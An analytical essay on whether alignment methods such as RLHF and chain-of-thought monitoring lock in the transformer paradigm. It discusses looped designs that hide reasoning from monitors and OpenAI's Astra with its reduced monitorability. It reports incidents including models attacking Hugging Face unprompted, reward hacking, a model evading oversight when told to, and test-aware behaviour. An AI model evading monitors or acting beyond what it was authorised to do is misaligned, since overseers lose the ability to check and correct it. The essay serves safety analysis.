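Two of OpenAI's own models provide a rough test of whether RLHF was necessary. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning and text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that only modestly favoured the newer model. But the older model had learned from outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so it also used human feedback, just without a reward model. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two.

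This affects how much Christiano's defence covers. If supervised training on well-chosen answers would have been enough for ChatGPT, then RLHF mattered less than Ngo and Habryka believe. But OpenAI's alignment team also developed the supervised version of InstructGPT, so alignment work might still deserve the credit or the blame. The team noted, however, that companies commonly tuned models on human data before releasing them. The supervised tuning would very likely have happened even if nobody had worried about alignment.

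### Sydney as evidence for both sides

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in Bing, which users came to know as Sydney, and it was sometimes hostile to them. Ngo writes that Sydney had no RLHF training and takes its behaviour as a sign that RLHF was important in making ChatGPT pleasant to use. Habryka had drawn the same lesson in 2023. He thought Sydney showed what the next best technique after RLHF could do, and that the result was not commercially viable.

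However, Habryka's and Ngo's claims about Sydney's training rest on the writer Gwern's guess about what Microsoft had done. Habryka acknowledged this, but Ngo states the guess as fact. Even if the guess is correct, Microsoft may simply have trained Sydney badly, as another participant in the 2023 discussion thought. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which earlier models without RLHF did not do. Gwern also pointed out that Sydney could search the web and that some users were deliberately putting text online for it to find. ChatGPT did not have this weakness at the time, so the two products differed in more than their tuning.

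Sydney also casts some doubt on the idea that investors and customers would have turned away from badly aligned models, since Microsoft released it anyway and some people found it charming. If its behaviour had driven customers away, the obvious remedy would have been more tuning. Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to add RLHF, which would have kept the company within the current paradigm. The episode therefore gives some support to the claim that RLHF made language models more valuable, but almost none to the claim that the industry would have looked for a different design without it.

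### Would a delay have made later progress faster?

Christiano had another reason for not holding RLHF back. He thought that without it, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and that investment would have risen faster from a lower starting point once they noticed their mistake. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang. On this view, slower early progress leads to more abrupt progress later, when there is less time to adapt.

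Ngo finds this kind of argument too convenient, since we would normally expect earlier work to allow more work later. He also observes that safety researchers have used overhangs to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness of AI, each time assuming that some other shortage would limit progress, but no shortage remains if they speed up every input. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends most of Christiano's reasoning in a comment on Ngo's essay but concedes that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect. Ngo probably has the stronger argument, at least about general AI progress.

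The overhang argument has an implication for entrenchment that neither man draws. The argument depends on the premise that language models would have caught up after a delay. If Christiano is right about that, withholding RLHF would have postponed the current paradigm without another replacing it, so RLHF cannot be what entrenched it. If he is wrong, and the lost time would never have been made up, AI as a whole might have moved more slowly. Other designs would have gained only if they had improved during the delay.

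### Why acceleration is not lock-in

There is good evidence that alignment researchers developed RLHF, that tuning with human feedback made language models far more useful, and that ChatGPT brought money into the field. The evidence that ChatGPT's success depended on RLHF in particular is weaker. The argument for lock-in also requires that, without this work, a different paradigm would have received enough additional money or people to matter.

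An example with invented numbers shows why the premise is necessary. Suppose investors put $90 billion a year into language models and $10 billion into other designs, and a popular chatbot then brings another $10 billion to language models. The other designs keep their $10 billion if investors would otherwise have spent the new money on housing, but have nothing left if investors took it from them. Language models receive $100 billion in both cases, so we can't tell from the amount ChatGPT attracted whether any alternative lost out. The estimates by Christiano and Habryka have the same limitation, since both concern how soon powerful AI arrives, not what kind of AI it will be.

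Even if the alternatives lose no money, they fall further behind, and in Arthur's model that can be enough to tip the market toward the leader. But this can only happen if the market has not already tipped, and language models had a large lead before RLHF reached many customers. Much of that lead came from people whose aim was not alignment. A participant in the discussion under Christiano's essay recalls that researchers at Google introduced the transformer and that Alec Radford's work on generative pretraining at OpenAI had nothing to do with alignment.

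OpenAI's commitment to scale also predates its chatbots. Pachocki dates it to around 2017, when the company saw steady gains from more computing power across several projects, including robotics and systems that learned by playing against themselves. OpenAI then sought much more computing power than it had planned and concentrated on a few directions that could use it. Pachocki attributes this narrowing to the gains from computing power and the wish to stay at the frontier. Ngo also rejects the journalist Karen Hao's view that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because he thinks it overlooks how quickly computing was getting cheaper.

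The history of DeepMind is better evidence for entrenchment. When Ngo worked there, the few people who thought seriously about general AI mostly expected it to need some kind of body, real or simulated. One team was developing a huge virtual world in which agents would hunt and eat each other, to repeat parts of evolution. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. Then Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language already contains what people have learned from living in the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving later led Sparrow, which added RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected the method to fail and later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

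Irving, an alignment researcher, did help move a wealthy laboratory from one approach towards another, but it is less clear that he closed off a promising successor. Ngo doesn't think anything ever came of the virtual world. OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, so DeepMind would soon have felt the competition whoever worked there. Irving also won the argument for language models before Sparrow existed, by pointing to what the models could do, so this is a case of alignment researchers favouring a paradigm rather than alignment methods holding it in place. Christiano made a similar distinction in 2023, when he said the big argument against his side's record was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all, not that they had worked on RLHF.

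Ngo's history gives no example of a laboratory or an investor dropping a different design because tuned language models had started to sell. Faster progress may also shorten the life of the current paradigm. Pachocki expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development. If language models help researchers find a better design, making those models useful earlier may have brought that design closer.

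## The view that current models should be kept because their reasoning can be read

Some safety researchers would welcome some entrenchment because they want to keep the written reasoning that a more efficient successor might do without, though few of them think current models are safe. A developer that kept the current design would give up some performance but could still see how its models reason, and it might not matter much if a successor came late.

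### Why a transformer has to write things down

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which computes a vector and passes it to the block above. A block can use what lower blocks computed for the current token and earlier ones, but nothing from higher blocks. At the top of the stack, the model picks a token that is added to the text entering at the bottom in the next round, and this token is the only information that gets from the top back to the bottom.

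Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has four blocks, and that each can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. Given ten steps, the model does four, writes down the result, does four more, writes down the new result, and then does the last two. A reader sees two intermediate results. If the calculation has four steps or fewer, the model can finish it without writing down any intermediate results.

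Opaque serial depth measures this hidden stretch. It is the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a state that people can read. Let L be the number of blocks in the stack, r the number of times the model runs the whole stack for each token, and n the number of tokens it processes in sequence. Counted in blocks, the depth is then

$$D_{\text{ordinary}} = L,\qquad D_{\text{looped}} = rL,\qquad D_{\text{feedback}} = nL.$$

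A feedback design here means one that sends the vector at the top of the stack back to the bottom along with the token. With 44 blocks, the depth is 44 in an ordinary transformer and 88 in one that loops twice. In a feedback design it is 44,000 after 1,000 tokens, and it keeps growing. So looping stretches the hidden part by a fixed factor, while feedback removes the limit. (Text diffusion models such as DiffusionGemma need a separate calculation, because they revise many positions at once.)

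Feedback designs exist only as research models. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* describes one from August 2026 that its developers tested on a base model with a billion parameters. The model wrote shorter reasoning on a set of maths problems without losing accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after they tuned it to follow instructions.

Models that didn't have to put their intermediate results into words might be both cheaper and more capable. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas a vector of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 64,000.

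### The argument for reading along

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025 by about forty researchers with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni as first authors, makes the best-known case for protecting readable reasoning. The harms that worry the researchers most, such as an AI system sabotaging a project or copying its own weights to another computer unnoticed, probably take a lot of planning, and planning takes working memory. For long chains of planning, a transformer has to use its written text as that memory. Pretraining on human writing also gives models a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary sense, so people can usually understand the text. For example, some models wrote things like "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

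Korbak and his co-authors distinguish reasoning that a model must write out from reasoning that it only tends to write out. Current models often write out their reasoning even when the task doesn't require it, which helps a monitor, but further training could easily change that tendency. The need to write is harder to train away because it comes from the architecture. But they claim only that some of the reasoning behind a hard task must appear in the text, and the part that appears could be the harmless part. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning.

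The practical case grew stronger in July 2026, when several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one at OpenAI had told them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

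Christiano made a related argument two years before the paper, in a 2023 essay about sharing information on language model capabilities. He called agents built from language models, which plan, take notes and call on tools in text, an unusually safe way to reach powerful AI. He compared two equally capable systems, a smaller model that works through many steps people can read and a larger one that does more of the work internally. He thought the first was easier to oversee and less likely to hide its aims, so he was fairly relaxed about work that speeds up language-model agents. Someone who accepts his argument should worry less about the money that RLHF brought in. But the comparison holds ability fixed and favours small models that write a lot, and developers have since made the models themselves much stronger.

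Neither argument is a reason to keep the whole current paradigm. The one in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* relies on limited depth, pretraining on human language, and reinforcement learning that leaves the reasoning ungraded. Developers could replace RLHF, or let a model's weights change after release, and still have readable reasoning, but they could also lose it without abandoning any part of the paradigm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* treats one change within the paradigm, the move to large-scale reinforcement learning on results, as a threat. In the RLHF era, people had written or judged nearly everything that shaped a model, whereas training on results puts no particular pressure on the reasoning to stay legible.

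The paper suggests that developers "consider whether to proceed" with an architecture that lacks readable reasoning, and explain the decision in the model's system card if they release it. It does not ask them to rule out new architectures. If grading the reasoning directly made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable, developers might reasonably accept the tradeoff. The paper also warns that researchers who protect readable reasoning unconditionally may miss better ways of making models safe, so people who support the method have recognized that it could entrench a design.

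### Disclosure, coordination and law

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose the mildest way to protect readable reasoning: making developers' reports on it fuller and easier to compare. They chose five measures from 21 candidates. The first would give qualified outsiders access to a model's raw reasoning and enough information about its architecture to check that it still needs to write out its reasoning. The other four are scores for how easily people can follow the reasoning, how well it matches what the model computed, how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses, and how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

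They then audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None reported all five measures, but each measure had been reported by at least one company, so reporting all five looks feasible. OpenAI has since moved some way towards the first measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and monitoring systems from inside the company. This is in some tension with how OpenAI has protected its models' reasoning so far. Pachocki recounts that the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users so that nobody would come under pressure to train that reasoning to look good. A second motive was to prevent competitors from copying the model.

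Disclosure may not be enough if keeping reasoning readable puts a company at a disadvantage. Davies and Bearman draw on earlier work by Delaney and colleagues on policy options for preserving readable reasoning, which points to the efficiency and capability a company could gain by dropping the natural-language bottleneck. A company might be willing to forgo that gain, but hesitate if its competitors would not do the same.

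In a September 2026 study that Raschka describes, looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute than ordinary models to predict text equally well, with computing per token held equal. This suggests that a company that refused to use looped models would give up roughly $68 million to $180 million in savings on a $1 billion training run. A company of OpenAI's size could afford that, but it would have to pay again for each new model while its rivals saved the money. Refusing a much deeper design could cost far more.

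Shared disclosure would let each company see what the others were doing, which might make restraint easier, but punishing a company that abandoned restraint would take a binding agreement or a law. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) makes a legal argument that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. It begins with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents involving Anthropic's and Google's models. After such an incident, someone has to establish what the system was doing and who should be held responsible, and the paper argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines this accountability. In the EU, developers that have signed the code of practice must already report on their evaluations to the AI Office.

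These proposals differ greatly in how much they would entrench the present design. Davies and Bearman's proposal would let developers build any design as long as they report on it, whereas a legal cap on opaque serial depth would rule out feedback designs even if someone found a good way to monitor them.

### What looping changes

In September 2026 this argument, until then mostly about research models, became one about a product. The dispute was over looped transformers.

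Raschka explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. It has 22 blocks and sends each token through all of them twice, so a token passes through 44 blocks but the model stores weights for only 22. This saves memory for weights, but the model still needs as much computation as an ordinary 44-block model and as much memory for cached data about earlier tokens. Nanbeige's developers also tried more than two passes and found that the extra passes brought small gains but made training slower and less stable.

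Looping seems to help with reasoning in particular. Raschka cites a 2025 study in which running the blocks again barely changed how much a model had memorised but improved its performance on multi-step maths problems. Models otherwise write out their working for such problems. In the ten-step calculation above, a four-block model that loops twice does eight steps before it has to write, so a reader sees one intermediate result instead of two. With three loops, the reader would see only the answer.

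Looping therefore reduces how much of its reasoning a model has to write down. A monitor then depends more on the model's habit of writing its reasoning out, which Korbak and his co-authors considered a weaker protection than the need to do so.

### The dispute over Astra

The Information's report that Astra used looping, or recurrent depth, appeared on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released the model. Its source, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. ("Neuralese" is researchers' slang for reasoning in internal vectors.)

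Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) also reports his more specific worry that the model could apparently solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, said that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

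Others worried more about the precedent. Several experts told Kahn that Astra's own reasoning might be no harder to follow, but that OpenAI would make the technique normal and its competitors would take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Showing that Astra is shallow doesn't answer this objection. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who wanted the company to lead work on an industry standard, told Pachocki that there was a problem even if OpenAI itself went no further.

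Pachocki replied publicly the day after the report, writing that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He gave the depth figure mentioned above, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but said the reasons were "not contingent on architecture changes".

OpenAI has stood behind that figure and the claim that Astra is harder to monitor, but it has not plainly confirmed the looping. When Hashim asked for details, the company pointed back to Pachocki's statement, which did not deny looping. OpenAI researchers came closest to an admission when they told critics that the company had limited its use of looping. In October, Davies and Bearman still said that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the architecture. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but points out that a model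 with twice as many ordinary blocks as GPT-4 would fit Pachocki's figure equally well. OpenAI has also not confirmed reports that it deliberately made Astra's reasoning less visible to improve the model's performance.

Pachocki's figure rules out a feedback design, the most worrying possibility, because depth in such a design grows with every token and couldn't stay within a factor of two of GPT-4's for long. The figure is less reassuring about Astra's ability to reason silently. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders know the ratio but not the number of blocks. More importantly, depth limits how many steps a model can take before it writes, but it is a poor guide to how much a well-trained model can do in each step. A modest depth therefore doesn't answer Greenblatt's observation about what Astra could do.

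The red line does not seem to appear in any text. Pachocki and Greenblatt both co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account. OpenAI did publish results. Its clearest shortcoming by the paper's standards was that it left people to learn about the architecture from a leak.

### What OpenAI measured

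Astra's system card reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability. Raschka suggests that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, uses far fewer tokens than its smaller sibling Luna for similar results, and this doesn't seem to have alarmed anyone. Length does affect monitorability, since OpenAI found in 2025 that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. But according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most of the output lengths compared. If so, shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decrease.

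OpenAI also tests how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought when told to. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated low scores on this test as reassuring, since a model that can't control its chain of thought can't easily disguise it. Forkast reports scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When testers instructed Astra to evade oversight, it sometimes succeeded.

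Astra had improved on most other measures of alignment. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, the company's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol. Astra was also better at staying within what its users had authorised. OpenAI released the model and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers use it with tools, which takes considerable computing power.

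Astra's considerably better behaviour may not make up for its somewhat less visible reasoning, because researchers partly rely on that reasoning to judge the behaviour. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do, and researchers often find this out by reading the chain of thought. If Astra writes less of what it has noticed, its good results become harder to interpret, though they may still be genuine. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of auditing alignment that don't rely on written reasoning.

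In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tried to separate the causes using two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes raised the first. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could raise the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

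It measured pretraining by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of eight, for example, means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers have been trying to lower perplexity for as long as there have been language models, because almost everything else, including silent reasoning, improves as it falls.

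Pachocki was a senior author on the November study, and its finding on architecture is in slight tension with what he wrote in September. The two are compatible if monitorability would be falling anyway and architecture makes it fall faster. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) supports that reading. It collects evidence that a model's perplexity closely predicts how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that architecture can add to this ability. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, Astra's ability to work without written reasoning on one benchmark is about 6.6 standard deviations above what the trend among earlier models would predict from its perplexity. OpenAI had included Astra when fitting its own trend, which made the model look unremarkable.

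If those figures are right, something besides better pretraining made Astra better at silent reasoning. Looping is an obvious candidate, though Astra no doubt differs from earlier models in other ways. According to the same summary, the longest task that an internal OpenAI model can do without visible reasoning would take a human about 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50. A plan that would take a skilled person several days would still require reasoning in text.

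The November study weakens the case for keeping current models more than the leak about Astra does. Of the four influences OpenAI examined, only architecture involves a departure from the present design. The other three are ordinary parts of building a better model within the current paradigm. An agreement to keep to shallow transformers would therefore remove only one cause of the decline. To stop the decline altogether, developers might have to stop improving pretraining, which would hold back the current paradigm.

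### Whether monitoring limited the design

OpenAI's researchers say that chain-of-thought monitoring kept Astra shallower than it would otherwise have been, and they may well be right. The company had already been shaping its training and products around the method for about two years. Deeper looping also had benefits. Raschka reports that in the experimental model Huginn, gains on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight loops, but maths and programming kept improving. A company interested only in reasoning ability might therefore have used more loops.

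On the other hand, Nanbeige's developers also stopped at two passes, because more weren't worth the extra compute. The September study of looped models ran only the middle half of the blocks twice. If Astra loops at all, efficiency alone might explain a limit of about two passes. OpenAI's statements can't settle the question because they all came after the leak.

OpenAI knew that monitorability had declined and said so publicly, but this clearly did not stop the release. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning, since the product was still on sale despite considerable criticism of the announcement. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also promised in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but did not define the limit.

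This matters for the idea that safety methods act as a condition of release. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to try to show that a model is safe enough. But a safety case can rest on several kinds of evidence, and when monitorability weakened, the company put more weight on its alignment tests and on wider monitoring. A method can block a new design only if no other method can replace it and someone has decided in advance what counts as failing, and neither condition was met in September 2026.

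There is little sign that safety methods delayed Astra either. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. If that work delayed the release, it did so because of Astra's abilities, and an ordinary transformer with the same abilities would have needed the same precautions. The Astra episode therefore gives some support to the idea that safety methods steer a successor, but almost none to the idea that they prevent or delay one.

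Pachocki expects AI progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", and wants companies' own commitments to become widely mandated safety bars. If he is right, monitoring could become a firm condition, which it wasn't for Astra. That wouldn't automatically favour the current paradigm, because the bottleneck would also slow present models as their reasoning becomes harder to read, and would help any successor that turned out to be easier to monitor.

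The models released since September have not reversed the trend. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although it still described the reasoning as legible and informative. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. The only figure for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Barlark, which puts the model's silent ability about 8 standard deviations above the earlier trend. Astra's 6.6 came from a different benchmark, so the new figure doesn't show a further rise, but it doesn't suggest a fall either.

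By December, draganover notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing what should come after chain-of-thought monitoring. One candidate is a monitor that reads a model's internal activations, which Pachocki hopes to combine with chain-of-thought monitoring. Good activation monitors would weaken the case for keeping current models, because a model that reasons in vectors also has activations to read.

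Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage after the usual training that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, including through training that compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. None of the three had lost monitorability through better pretraining, the cause that worries OpenAI most, so it is uncertain whether the method would help in that case.

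## The view that safety methods do not hold successors back

OpenAI released Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, as one would expect if safety methods have little influence on how companies design AI. People who think these methods do not hold successors back give three different reasons. Some think that computing power, chips and competition determine the paradigm. Others think that a successor may need only a few new ideas and could arrive soon. A third group expects a very different kind of AI to come whatever today's safety researchers do. This group worries about obsolescence rather than lock-in, because it expects today's safety methods not to work on the new AI, which would leave people unprepared. Some of the premises conflict, so evidence for one argument can count against another.

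### Computing power, chips and competition

Pachocki thinks progress in AI comes mainly from more computing power. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make while scaling up, and notes that the people who make them tend to have access to a lot of compute. OpenAI's early history fits this view. One of the projects that persuaded the company to scale up was a language model built from recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time. OpenAI later switched to transformers and kept scaling. No safety method prevented the switch, but there were hardly any safety methods for language models at the time, so this is weak evidence about what would happen now.

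Chips also favour some designs over others. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time were bad at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. In the 2000s, researchers began training networks on graphics chips, which were made for video games and do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

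Chipmakers have since designed hardware specifically for neural networks, which makes it more expensive to try anything unusual. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on specialised AI chips. In 2020 a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it paid off only if people used it for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore design for models that already make money. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same reasoning to current language models and warns that chips built for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, even if it would be better in the long run.

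*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues more hopefully that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so creating a market for them. That may work for a modest change, but few research groups could persuade a chipmaker to spend $80 million on an untested idea.

The hardware lottery is itself a theory of lock-in, so someone who accepts it can still believe that the current paradigm is entrenched, but more by chips than by safety methods. The two causes are also not fully separate. Hooker explains that investors pay for neural-network chips because neural networks have profitable uses. If RLHF helped make language models profitable, it also helped attract investment in the chips that now favour them. Nobody has measured this indirect effect, and it depends on the same disputed question of how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's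 success.

Competition is harder to trace back to safety work. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is steering its research towards AI that improves itself because the company believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he does not necessarily think greatly speeding up deep learning is right for the research community as a whole. A company under that much pressure would probably also switch to a better design if its rivals did, and replace its safety tools in the process.

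### When a small cost decides the outcome

Even if safety methods matter much less than chips or computing power, they could still decide a close contest. Let g be what a developer would gain from a successor's better performance, h the cost of giving up chips and software that suit the present design, and s the cost of replacing the safety tools. The developer switches if g is greater than h + s, so safety costs change the decision only when

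$$h < g < h+s.$$

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that h is $10 billion and s is $1 billion. Safety costs then matter only if the successor is worth between $10 billion and $11 billion. If every value from zero to $40 billion were equally likely, the chance of this would be one in 40.

This argument is a fair reply to the claim that safety methods usually decide which design wins, but it is less convincing against the claim that they delay successors. A successor that keeps improving has to pass through the range where the burden of safety work matters. In Arthur's model, even a brief delay could also let the leading technology build a lead that a rival never closes.

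### How soon a successor could arrive

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by the writer Scott Alexander, addresses a different question. It responds to people who argue that fully general AI must be far away because language models can never become it. Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion.

He lists the main steps that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, RLHF in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. A successor would very likely still use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well, so it would not have to start from scratch. Even well-known critics of language models, such as Yann LeCun, mostly object to the transformer step.

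To estimate how long the next step of that size might take, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which holds that something that has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so his central guess is nine more years. His figures fit a simple formula, in which t is the time since the last comparable advance and the chance of another within x years is

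$$P = \frac{x}{t+x}.$$

This gives a 25% chance within three years for the transformer, and within about five years for an advance as large as deep learning, which is 16 years old.

These estimates depend heavily on which past advance is used for comparison. If the successor only has to be as big a step as chain of thought, which is two years old, the same formula gives a 25% chance that it arrives within eight months. If it has to be as big a step as the multilayer network, the formula gives a 25% chance within about 20 years. The rule also does not account for what researchers are working on. But it does show that needing a new paradigm is not a good reason to expect a long wait.

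Alexander also expects developers to adopt a successor quickly once they want one. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large computers now exist. He thinks leading companies will not risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, after which progress will return to its earlier pace.

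In this account, the current paradigm persists because it still works, and safety methods play no part. But the prediction of a few months depends on existing computers suiting the new design, and capsule networks show that they might not. It also leaves out the time needed to build new safety tests and monitors. If that took six months and could not happen alongside other work, it might double the delay.

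Six months is short compared with nine years, but it could matter a lot in a period of fast progress. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring advances at least as large as those of the past three. In that time, a company that waited until it had finished its safety work could lose its lead to one that did not wait. Safety methods would then have little effect on when the successor appeared, but a large effect on who built it and how carefully.

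### The fear that safety work will become obsolete

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks that most safety researchers are preparing for the wrong kind of AI. He set out the argument in two essays in 2025, *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*. It has five steps:

- Language models will never become fully general AI. Such an AI could, for example, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Byrnes says openly that he does not defend this premise in the essays.
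- Another learning algorithm can do it. Human brains manage such things, their design is simple enough to fit in our genome, and nobody yet knows how they work. Byrnes expects someone to rediscover the method, and calls the result brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence).
- The new AI will be cheap and will improve suddenly. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train it to human level. He expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years, after at most about 30 person-years of research.
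- Today's safety methods will not work on it.
- Researchers therefore have to prepare while the new approach still looks unimpressive, because afterwards there will be too little time.

The fourth step depends on where an AI's abilities come from. Byrnes illustrates this with partly made-up probabilities that a model will produce a difficult mathematical proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Measured in factors of ten, about 95% of that improvement comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate human text. RLHF then only has to favour the more helpful of the human-like behaviours the model already has, and the penalty for drifting keeps the model close to those behaviours.

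A brain-like AI would learn all its behaviour from rewards, so there would be no well-behaved starting model to stay close to. Byrnes thinks training it hard against a model of human approval would teach it to avoid getting caught. Testing a frozen version would also reveal less, because the AI would keep learning afterwards. A weaker AI could not easily supervise it either. If the stronger AI had spent six months planning a company, the supervisor could not judge a single decision without learning most of what led to it.

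Even if current safety methods fit the successor badly, Byrnes doesn't expect the difficulty of replacing them to protect the current paradigm. The people he thinks will develop the successor work with small experimental models and publish their results openly, so they don't need a large data centre or permission to release a product. Once the method is known, he thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could use it, and rules for a few large companies wouldn't apply to most of them. He also suspects that campaigns against language models help these researchers, who can present their work as the safer alternative. If so, safety concerns about the current paradigm may slightly speed up its replacement.

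In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, written in early 2022, John Wentworth makes a milder case that does not require a sudden leap in ability. Over the previous ten years, attention in AI had moved from image classifiers to image generators and then to language models. His example of how such shifts set research back is the team led by Chris Olah, which had studied the internals of image networks and then, as far as he could tell, had to start almost from scratch on transformers.

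Wentworth advises researchers to look for principles that will survive a change of paradigm, as Emmy Noether's did. In 1918, Noether proved that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Her proof covered only classical physics, but the principle still held in quantum mechanics. Wentworth also predicted that the next paradigm was less than five years away. Almost five years later, transformers trained on text are still the standard, although reinforcement learning has changed how they are trained. So far, safety researchers have had more time to use their methods than he expected.

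### Objections to the obsolescence argument

The premise that language models have permanent limits looks weaker than it did in 2025. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes withdrew his prediction that the models would "plateau" and said he was somewhat surprised by how much they could do. He still thought they struggled more the further a task was from their training data.

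In a comment under *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt, the Redwood Research researcher who criticised Astra's reported design, disputes the claim that safety methods will not transfer. He compares language models with MuZero, a 2019 system that learned from rewards, and thinks RLHF, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI could work on both kinds of system. He also expects a gradual change, in which developers use language models as parts of a system more like MuZero. A comment under *Foom & Doom 1* makes the similar point that even a brain-like AI would probably perform better if it also learned by imitating a large amount of good human data.

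In partial reply, Byrnes argues that if language models ever became fully general, it would probably be because rewards shaped more of their behaviour and human text less, which would remove the main reason they behave well now. The same could happen to a hybrid. Greenblatt accepts that a change can affect ability gradually and still make a large difference to safety. But a gradual change would give researchers weaker versions of the new AI to study, and Byrnes's warning depends on them not having that chance.

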